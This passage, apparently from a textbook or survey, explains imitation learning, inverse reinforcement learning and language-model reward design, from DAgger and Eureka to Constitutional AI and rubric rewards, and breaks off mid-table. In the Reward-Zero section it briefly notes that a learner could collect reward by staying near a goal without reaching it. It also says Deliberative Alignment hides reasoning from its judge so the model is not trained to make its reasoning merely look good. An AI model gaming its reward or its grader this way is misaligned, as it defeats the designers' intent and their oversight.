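After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate that the best available policy can achieve on the collected states, and $u$ is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the episode's length, $T$. If one wrong action sends the vehicle over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

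On the floating track, with about a thousand new data points per round, the kart trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen. With an earlier method that also let the learner influence where the expert gave advice, the kart still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds. In the Mario experiment, DAgger's policy covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long. The expert there was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it could answer thousands of queries. A human expert has to stay available through every round, and someone has to run a partly trained policy in the environment, which is riskier with a real car than with a simulated kart.

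### How bad compounding is in practice

For over a decade the square of $T$ was the usual argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that it is partly a product of the analysis. The older argument bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies, as if a long demonstration taught no more than a short one. They bounded instead how far the learner's episodes as a whole differ from the expert's. With $n$ demonstrations and a choice among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the two guarantees are, up to a constant,

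$$\frac{T^2 \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{(older analysis)} \qquad\qquad \frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{(Foster and colleagues)}$$

The second holds for the logarithmic loss given above, which practitioners already use. It requires that the same policy be used at every step, that the expert always act the same way in the same state, and that the expert's policy be among the candidates. Under those conditions, no method that queries the expert interactively, including DAgger, can do better in general. If the expert's choices are partly random, the squared term can return.

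In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse relative to the expert as episodes got longer. Small text-generation experiments gave similar results, with some complications. They still think that cloning is probably unstable in practice and that interactive methods probably help, but that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

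Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle or a torque, and a small deviation can grow at every step. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound at most quadratically in discrete problems but can compound exponentially in continuous control, and no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this. A common countermeasure is action chunking, in which the policy chooses its next $k$ actions from the current state and carries them all out before observing the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that over $T$ steps the error can multiply by up to $2^T$ without chunking and by about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ with it, if the policy fits the demonstrator well over the whole chunk.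 For 20 steps and chunks of ten, chunking reduces the factor from about a million to about 120. A policy that predicts each action from an older state gets exactly the same reduction.

These are worst cases. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that several ways of reducing compounding errors in robot policies only modestly changed the best number of actions to execute before observing again. That number depended much more on whether the demonstrator had acted on the current state alone or also on earlier events. Compounding errors had a large effect only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. The classic objection to cloning, that errors compound, is therefore strongest when demonstrations are few and actions are continuous, and considerably weaker for a language model trained on a million written answers.

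### Inferring the reward

A clone also learns only what the expert did, not what the expert was trying to achieve, and more data of the same kind does not fix this. Abbeel and Ng observe that following a recorded path down the highway fails because the other cars are in different places each time. They regard the reward function as the most compact and transferable description of a task, and therefore as what a learner should infer from a demonstration. A learner with the right reward could also outperform the expert.

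Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two of the three authors of the theorem on safe reward shaping, set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by describing every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving like the expert from then on. The expert's behaviour is optimal if, in every state,

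$$Q(s, a_{\text{expert}}) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a standard solver can find rewards that satisfy them all. Many reward functions do, so Ng and Russell suggested picking the one that separates the expert's behaviour most sharply from the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng made the search practical for larger problems with *feature matching*. The designer lists features $\phi$ of a state, such as "in the right lane" or "in a collision", and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ collects on average. The expected return is then simply

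$$G(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

A learner that collects nearly the same feature totals as the expert earns nearly the same return, whatever weights the reward gives those features. It can therefore match the expert's performance even if nobody identifies the reward.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights with ordinary reinforcement learning and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin over all of them. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and hardly at all on the number of states. In a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, a few recorded episodes brought its performance close to the expert's, while a program that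 copied the expert's move in each square needed far more.

Abbeel and Ng then demonstrated five driving styles, some of them highly unsafe, for two minutes each in a simulator. Three of the styles are enough to show what the method can learn. The collision figures are roughly the share of driving time spent in collision.

| Style demonstrated | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Inferred weight on a collision |
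|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The second and third drivers both crashed often, but only the second was trying to. The inferred weights reflect this difference. For the third driver, the weight on collisions is close to zero, while the weight on the middle lane is 0.81. However, the theory does not guarantee sensible weights, and a person chose the final policies by inspecting the candidates.

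The widest-margin approach has trouble with experts who slip up. Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 what is now the more common form, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that better trajectories are more likely, but that any trajectory is possible. In an environment without chance, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to the exponential of its return:

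$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{G(\tau')}}$$

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With only two trajectories to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for preference comparisons. A trajectory worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, so small mistakes are common and large ones rare under the model. Training searches for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best weights make the model's expected feature totals equal the expert's.

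### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The all-zero reward satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities because it makes all actions equally good, so whatever the expert did was optimal. Martin's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists other rewards that no demonstration can exclude: the same constant in every state, five times the true reward, and the true reward plus potential-based shaping. The maximum-entropy model does rule out the all-zero reward, because that reward makes every trajectory equally likely and a purposeful demonstration therefore very unlikely.

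Doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that kind of ambiguity is harmless. The problem arises when rewards agree wherever the expert has been but disagree elsewhere. For example, a person might demonstrate Hungry Thirsty with food and water in adjacent corners, three moves apart, going back and forth between them as the designer wants. We can compare the success measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], with the flawed list [−1, 0.5, 1, 1]. To keep the sums exact, this example ignores the inner walls and discounting, and assumes that thirst arrives only after exactly ten steps of eating.

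| Distance | Reward | One round trip | Drinking for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves (17 steps) | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 |
| 3 moves (17 steps) | [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] | 9 | 8.5 |
| 6 moves (23 steps) | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 |
| 6 moves (23 steps) | [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] | 7.5 | 11.5 |

When food and water are three moves apart, going back and forth between them is the best policy under both lists, so a perfect demonstration fits both. If they are then placed in opposite corners, six moves apart, a learner that inferred the second list will stand at the water and drink. Experts made the same mistake when they wrote such lists by hand, but here nobody wrote anything down for a colleague to check beforehand.

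Under the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations can distinguish the success measure from the flawed list only if the model assumes how careless the demonstrator is. Under the success measure, the round trip beats drinking by 10 points, so the person should hang about at the water only once for every 22,000 or so round trips. Under the flawed list, the gap is half a point, so the person should hang about once for every 1.6 trips. A person who never hangs about is therefore evidence for the success measure. But multiplying the flawed list by 20, to [−20, 10, 20, 20], makes its gap 10 points too. The scaled list expresses the same wrong preferences in a person who slips less often, so never hanging about no longer favours the success measure.

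Ramachandran and Amir dealt with the ambiguity by assigning a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. Their Bayesian version computes these probabilities from prior knowledge and the expert's actions. A learner that considered both lists plausible after the first demonstration would at least have a reason for caution when the water moved to the far corner.

### Separating goals from mistakes

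The dependence on an assumed level of carelessness is a small instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. They then assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state, which no real learner could. Further observation would therefore add nothing, and the learner only has to work out which pair produced the behaviour.

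A machine cannot work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone. A person who walks back and forth between food and water may want to be fed and plan well, or she may want nothing and move by habit. She may value each action for its own sake, liking to eat when she is at the food and to walk when she is at the water. Or she may want to be hungry but plan so badly that she always picks the worst action for that goal. All four explanations predict the same behaviour, but a machine that helped her according to the last one would starve her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever policy the machine adopts, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

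Results like this are common in learning theory, and the usual answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why that answer fails here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program already contains the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward yields it. Given the behaviour, a few more lines produce the pair "no goals, pure habit" or the pair in which she values each action for its own sake. These empty explanations are therefore among the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so preferring simple explanations doesn't help distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite either.

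The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate model of a human planner would have to include such effects and their sizes. This half of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, while the first half is a proof that depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

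People often judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine would need some of them too. Their result undercuts the claim that demonstrations spare the designer from specifying anything, since someone still has to write the model of how people err. It does not rule out inverse reinforcement learning with a stated model of the demonstrator, which is how everyone practises it.

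### Assumptions about human error

One reply is to model human error better. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences along with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or discounting the future in a way that makes people give in to temptations they had planned to resist. A later proposal starts by assuming that errors are random, then lets a flexible planner adapt to the systematic errors in the data.

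The model of error may itself be wrong, and the grid shows how much that can matter. Suppose the person's goal really is the success measure. After each drink she usually makes a round trip, but one time in ten her phone rings and she stays at the water for as long as a trip would take. Under the success measure, the maximum-entropy model gives each lapse a probability of about 1 in 22,000, whereas under the flawed list it gives 38%. The evidence therefore favours the flawed list by more than 100 to 1 after nine trips and one lapse, and by more than 13,000 to 1 after eighteen trips and two lapses. More demonstrations strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer because the model doesn't allow for this kind of error.

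Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive mathematically how far a demonstrator may depart from the assumed model before this happens. They cover the three most common models, which are perfect optimality and two versions of noisy choice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) assumes that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely right, and examines whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward. In the ringing phone example, a small error in the model leads to a large one in the reward.

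When a program infers a reward from demonstrations, modelling the right kind of imperfection in the demonstrator can matter more than getting its size right. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning a grid task while a program inferred the reward from their behaviour. When the program assumed that the demonstrators already knew what they were doing, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. When it allowed for learning but used the wrong value for a parameter of how they learned, it usually did far better. For a demonstrator with a true value of 0.5, any assumed value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

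### More environments and deliberate teaching

Another reply is to observe the person in more environments. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour across a rich enough range of environments removes the harmful ambiguity between rewards. In the grid, one extra demonstration is enough if food and water are in opposite corners, because the two lists then lead to different behaviour. But the result assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't address the possibility that the woman might be trying to be hungry and failing, which fits her behaviour in every layout.

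Demonstrators can also help by making their intentions easier to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes that the person is just doing the task, but people who know they are teaching behave differently. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of how a teacher should choose demonstrations to convey a task, and found in two experiments that participants changed their behaviour as the model predicted. Even standard algorithms, which do not account for teaching, inferred rewards better from these deliberate demonstrations than from ordinary behaviour. A policy trained by behavioural cloning might not benefit in the same way, since it would copy any exaggeration as if it were part of the task.

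In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model learning from demonstrations as a game in which both the person and the robot want to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. They prove that performing the task as well as possible, as if alone, is generally not the person's best strategy, because it can be worth giving up some reward now to make the goal clearer to the robot. In Hungry Thirsty, a good teacher would ask for the layout with the longest walk and demonstrate there.

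To do that, the teacher has to foresee the misunderstanding. Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study overlooked the long walk when they wrote their rewards, and a teacher who also overlooked it would have little reason to demonstrate it.

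## The case for natural language

People who show someone how to do a task usually talk as well, because a sentence can clear up what a demonstration leaves ambiguous. Suppose a person steers the Hungry Thirsty learner back and forth between food and water three moves apart. More perfect demonstrations in that layout won't show whether she has in mind the success measure or the flawed list [−1, 0.5, 1, 1]. She can resolve this by adding that drinking matters only because it lets the animal eat.

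*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this advantage. Its example is an agent that negotiates a salary. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn negotiator, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want a versatile one. Versatility has no obvious formula. Learning it from labelled examples takes many of them, and a user who wants a different style needs a new set. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people negotiate, so a few words describing the style might be enough.

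Su, Sun and Yu (2026) go further in *The End of Reward Engineering*, arguing that hand-written rewards for teams of agents are becoming obsolete. One of their reasons, that a description can stay correct when the environment changes, also applies to single learners. "Avoid collisions and move as many goods as possible" fits two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital, while a set of tuned weights may fit only the case it was tuned for. Similarly, in Hungry Thirsty, the flawed list goes wrong once the water is a few moves further away, but "Keep the animal fed" is still correct wherever the water is.

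The essay has no experiments of its own, and some of its evidence supports a different conclusion. It counts DeepSeek's R1 as a success for objectives stated in natural language, although DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards. Su and colleagues also concede that two language models may turn the same sentence into quite different rewards.

### A language model as the judge

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 as a *language-model judge*, which reads a goal and a record of behaviour and scores the behaviour. For each episode, a program joins four pieces of text into a prompt:

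1. a description of the task, such as the rules of the negotiation;
2. the user's goal, as a description or as a few examples with explanations;
3. a record of what the learner did, translated into words;
4. a question about whether this behaviour meets the goal.

GPT-3 answers yes or no, and a second program turns the answer into 1 or 0. The learner trains on that number as it would on any other reward, without reading any of the text. The user writes the second piece once, before training starts.

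The first test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The learner had to reject the offers its user would reject, for instance anything below 30% of the money, but the prompt never stated the rule. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small supervised model trained on the same ten, because the rule is easy to learn. With only one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which could not use the explanation, got worse. Removing the explanation from GPT-3's prompt lowered its labelling accuracy by about 32 points and the trained agent's accuracy by 29, so most of the benefit in the one-example case came from the explanation.

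The second test gave GPT-3 no examples. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose one of two moves, which makes four outcomes. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcomes satisfied a well-known idea, such as equal rewards or the greatest total welfare. Naming the idea improved labelling accuracy by 48% on average over a prompt that left it out. The gain fell to 36% when they shuffled which moves led to which rewards, perhaps because GPT-3 had seen these famous games in their usual form. Agents trained on the answers were always right for total welfare and equality, and right 75% of the time for Pareto-optimality (neither player can gain without the other losing) and Rawlsian fairness (the worse-off player gets as much as possible).

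In the hardest test, an agent called Alice negotiated with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. Alice had to learn a versatile, stubborn, competitive or push-over style. For each style, GPT-3's prompt included three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a brief reason. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels were 46% more accurate on average than agents trained with a supervised model that had the same three examples, and 4% less accurate than agents trained on the true reward. The supervised model needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labelling accuracy.

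One result from this test shows that accurate labelling does not guarantee a well-trained agent. For the versatile style, the supervised model labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but it did so by answering "no" 96% of the time, which was usually right because most of the behaviour it saw was not versatile. An agent that gets a "no" almost whatever it does has little to learn from, and the one trained this way did much worse than the one trained with GPT-3.

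Finally, ten people each chose a style for their own agent, and some invented one, such as polite or ambitious. Each person picked three example negotiations and explained whether Alice had shown the style. They later rated how well their agents matched it, giving an average of 3.72 out of 5, against 1.56 for agents trained with the yes and no labels flipped. An agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline, so the pilot shows only that people's explanations move the agent toward the style they want. It doesn't compare explanations with a reward function or demonstrations.

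The method requires someone to write new programs for each task to turn episodes into text and answers into numbers. A yes-or-no reward treats a near miss like a complete failure. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a judge can do now. When Kwon and colleagues reworded the prompt for the stubborn style, GPT-3 beat the supervised model with every version, and the quality of the explanations mattered most.

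### What one sentence leaves to the model

Suppose the owner in Hungry Thirsty writes, "Keep the animal fed as much of the time as you can." To turn this into rewards, a language model must fill in at least five missing details.

- What "fed" means. In this world the animal is hungry at any step unless it ate on the step before. In ordinary speech, an animal that had a good breakfast is fed until the evening.
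- Whether thirst matters for its own sake. The sentence doesn't mention it, and the success measure ignores it. A model with ordinary ideas about looking after animals might subtract points for thirst, which the owner may or may not want.
- Whether drinking earns anything. The animal can't eat while thirsty, so a reward for drinking looks like a helpful hint. It is also the hint that kept so many of the experts' learners at the water.
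- Which period counts. The owner means all 200 steps equally. A judge that reads only the end of the record, or a learner with a low discount factor, works to a different goal.
- How much is "as much as you can". By the rough sum used earlier, which ignores thirst on the walk, a good policy keeps the animal fed on about 118 of the 200 steps when food and water are three moves apart and on about 69 when they are nine apart. If a yes-or-no judge draws the line at 100, a perfect learner in the far layout never earns a reward.

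Some of these gaps are harmless if the model makes the most obvious choice. A program that gives a reward of 1 when the animal is not hungry and 0 otherwise produces the list [0, 0, 1, 1], which is exactly what the owner wants. A short sentence is usable only because the model applies common sense, but common sense can also add preferences that the owner never had. A longer sentence would close some of the gaps, though more detail is not always better.

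### Reward code

A judge has to read the learner's behaviour throughout training. With *reward code*, a language model writes the reward function as a program before training begins, and the program then scores the behaviour. People can read and test the program as they would a reward function written by an engineer.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), split the translation into two steps, both of which use GPT-4. For the request that a robot dog stand up on two feet, GPT-4 first fills in a template: the torso should pitch up by 90 degrees, its centre should be 0.7 metres high, the front feet should be 0.7 metres off the ground. A second prompt turns this description into code that sets the numbers in a formula:

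$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far a quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, for example the torso's height minus 0.7. The function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights, but engineers wrote the terms in advance. The system succeeded at 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills. It chose actions with a planner that recalculated the best ones at every step, instead of training a policy. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can turn instructions into good rewards, but not that a reinforcement learner can train on those rewards.

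*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed terms and used reinforcement learning. Given the instruction and a description of the environment as Python classes, GPT-4 wrote a complete reward program, including rewards for intermediate stages such as reaching for an object before lifting it. Running the code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 tasks with robot arms, the generated rewards did about as well as rewards tuned by experts, or better. Xie and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the experts' rewards, so the comparison did not favour the generated ones.

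Their experiments also show how an instruction can be underspecified. They told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, which it can do either way up. After watching a video of the result, the user wrote that the torso should be the other way round, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward accordingly. Similarly, a robot told to open a cabinet can pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to break something. Few people would think to mention the handle until they saw the robot do it wrong. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of such comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the first program was already fairly good.

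### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the user's comments with an automatic search. For each task it runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any reward code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. A *fitness function*, a measure of success that comes with the task, scores the policies.
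4. The program keeps the reward with the best-scoring policy and writes a summary of how the fitness and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the reward and the summary, writes 16 new versions, and the search returns to step 2.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, so GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward functions per task. The summary in step 4 helps GPT-4 locate faults. For instance, if the penalty for spinning too fast hardly changed during training, its weight or formula may need work, which the fitness score alone would not show. Leaving the individual reward terms out of the summary lowered average performance by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tried it.

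Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did as well or better on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. They also helped a simulated five-fingered hand learn to spin a pen, after Ma and colleagues had trained it to turn the pen to chosen positions. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. Starting the search from a human-written reward produced a better reward than either the human's or Eureka's own. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had the same difficulty.

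Like those experts, Eureka may also overfit its rewards to the algorithm used to test them. Each search keeps the best of 80 candidates as measured with one algorithm, PPO, and the final comparison uses PPO too.

### The part that people still write

Eureka needs a fitness function as well as a description of the task in words. Someone has to write that function, and in these experiments it came with the benchmark. For the 20 two-handed tasks, it is 1 if the hands succeeded and 0 if not. The search keeps whichever reward scores best on the fitness function, so it follows that function wherever the function and the description disagree.

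Singh, Lewis and Barto first stated the problem formally, with a fitness function. In Hungry Thirsty, fitness is the number of steps the agent spends fed. Written as a reward, this is [0, 0, 1, 1], which every algorithm in the experts' study could learn from. A designer who has the fitness function Eureka needs therefore already has a good reward and does not need Eureka's search.

Eureka is more useful when the measure of success is correct but too sparse to learn from, for example when a robot hand almost never catches an object by chance. GPT-4 then writes extra reward terms to guide learning, and the fitness function measures whether they lead to success. This automates reward shaping, the laborious part of writing a reward, but the designer still has to define success.

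Written comments can add something that the measure leaves out, as Ma and colleagues showed with a running humanoid. A person watched the robot and wrote comments, which replaced the automatic summary. When 20 other people compared videos, a large majority preferred this robot to the one from the ordinary search. It ran a little slower but with a steadier gait.

Later search methods still rely on a fitness function. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward terms that worked and builds new rewards from them. Over 17 tasks, it had higher averages than Eureka and a third method, although Eureka had the best result on eight tasks and MLREF on six. The choice of language model to write the terms mattered more than any part of the method. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut average performance to 41% of its original level, while removing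 the pool cut it to 73%.

### Describing how to do a task

Designers often already have a reward for completing a task but have difficulty specifying how the learner should do it. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*. In one of their simulations, a rescue robot has to deliver supplies, and a person also asks it to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and to avoid dangerous areas while carrying them.

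The rule about order depends on what the robot delivered last, so a Markov reward cannot express it unless the state records the last delivery. Qian and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-4o, to write two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask and can refer to the previous subtask, and the other scores the individual movements within a subtask.

GPT-4o writes this code without access to a fitness function, but natural language specifies only how the agent should do the task. The designers still specify the task itself by hand, with a reward for the whole task and another for completing each subtask, and they discard any policy that falls below a threshold on these rewards.

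Among rewards that let the rescue robot finish its job, 77% of two-level ones also led it to follow the ordering rule perfectly, compared with 12.5% of single-level ones. In a simulated kitchen, the person wanted vegetables chopped in a particular order. A single-level reward can express that preference, but only 10% of single-level rewards did so successfully, compared with 93% of two-level ones. Thirty people who watched videos without knowing which method was used mostly agreed, rating the two-level agents 4.47 out of 5 for chopping in the right order and the single-level agents 1.70.

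When GPT-4o had to write a single-level reward for the rescue task, it often used variables that did not exist, such as one for the last item delivered. It had apparently understood the request but could not express it in that format. Some failures to follow an instruction may therefore come from the reward format rather than from the language model misunderstanding the instruction.

### Judging from video

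A gait can be hard to specify in a reward function even when people recognise it easily. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. If the robot is rewarded for forward motion, it may learn to pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. A training summary like Eureka's might not reveal the fault, because the robot still moves fast enough.

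ROOT adds a model that judges the robot's behavior from video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reward code, reinforcement learning trains a policy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro views the robot from several angles and describes how its behavior differs from the request. The program stores every attempt, including failures, in a tree that links each reward to the earlier one it revised, so Claude can return to a promising reward if later changes made things worse. The program then compares the written descriptions and selects the policy that seems to match the request best. Simulator measurements still inform the search, but the final choice depends on how a model interprets the person's request.

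Sadikoglu and colleagues tested which parts mattered on three unusual gaits: a crab's sideways crawl, a spider's creep and a canter. Three other video-language models scored the behaviour out of 5, and a separate measure used the simulator's data on the robot's movements.

| Version of ROOT | Models' average score | Average match in simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| Without earlier experiments | 2.80 | 10.7% |
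| Without earlier experiments or video feedback | 1.84 | 1.9% |

Over all seven tasks, the models gave ROOT 4.14 on average and the best earlier method 3.56. People preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait, which is a much smaller advantage than the table might suggest. The models' scores are also not reliable evidence by themselves, since the models gave one rival method 3.94 out of 5 for a trot that had a 0% match in the simulator data. The simulator measurements are incomplete too, because people preferred ROOT's crab and spider gaits even though other methods did better on foot contacts.

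A faster way to judge images is to compare them directly with a sentence. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure how closely a camera image resembles a goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". This takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about two seconds when a model describes the scene first. On images from successful attempts, the score rose from one stage of the task to the next only 72% of the time, so it often missed real progress. *Reward-Zero* treats the score as a potential, as in safe reward shaping, but also adds a bonus at every step near the goal. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover that bonus, and a learner might gain more reward by staying near the goal without reaching it. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the score to hand-written rewards led to faster learning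 and more successes than using those rewards alone.

### Written principles for language models

Robots usually have at least some measurable goal. Much less can be measured when a language model answers questions about medicine, grief or burglary, and written descriptions of the intended behavior are now an ordinary part of training these models. The descriptions can be used at several points in training.

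Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. The training uses the principles in two stages. In the first, a model that is helpful but not yet harmless answers a provocative question, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. A program then adds a principle and prompts the model to criticise and rewrite its answer. This can happen several times, with a principle drawn at random each time. Developers then train a model to give the final version in response to the original question. This training data excludes the principles and criticisms, so the model learns only from the corrected answers.

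In the second stage, a model reads a question, two possible answers and one of the principles, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices in the usual way. The principles therefore influence the learner through a reward model that approximates a language model's interpretation of them.

People who compared the two assistants found the new one less harmful than the earlier one, which was trained on human labels for harm. The earlier assistant had also learned to dodge difficult questions, because the people labelling its answers had rewarded evasion. With written principles, the developers could ask for explained refusals instead, and they could change the goal by editing a sentence and generating new labels. Tens of thousands of private labels are hard for anyone to summarise. But humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness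 and those used to train the initial model, and Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, trains a model to reason about the text of its safety policy. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, receives a question and the relevant policy. It writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then gives an answer. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. Developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on the question, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with the policy in its prompt scores the answers. Developers hide the reasoning from this judge so that training does not push the model to make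 its reasoning look good. Deliberative Alignment therefore trains the learner on reasoning about the rules as well as on answers that conform to them, while Constitutional AI trains it on the answers.

### Rubrics

A general principle may be too vague for a particular question. "Be accurate" does not tell a judge which facts an answer about chest pain must contain. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, and it can be specific to one question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually from a reference answer. During training, a judge checks the learner's answer against them. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

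$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Checking a mathematics problem against a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics can also supplement such checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that rewards sound reasoning as well as the right final answer, since an automatic check of the answer alone cannot distinguish a good derivation from one that reached the answer by luck.

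Like the numbers in the experts' Hungry Thirsty lists, fixed weights can each seem reasonable but add up to a misleading total. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known mistake 0.9. On a rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that includes the essential point and avoids the mistake, but does nothing else, scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses the essential point but meets the other three criteria gets the same score, though few doctors would call the two answers equally good.

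The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and let it choose one overall score. This worked better in most of the tests but made the reward less transparent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, it improved results by up to 31% compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than using specific rubrics.

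A smaller experiment used training questions from HealthBench itself, which allowed a comparison with rubrics by doctors and with plain imitation.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench questions held back from training |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
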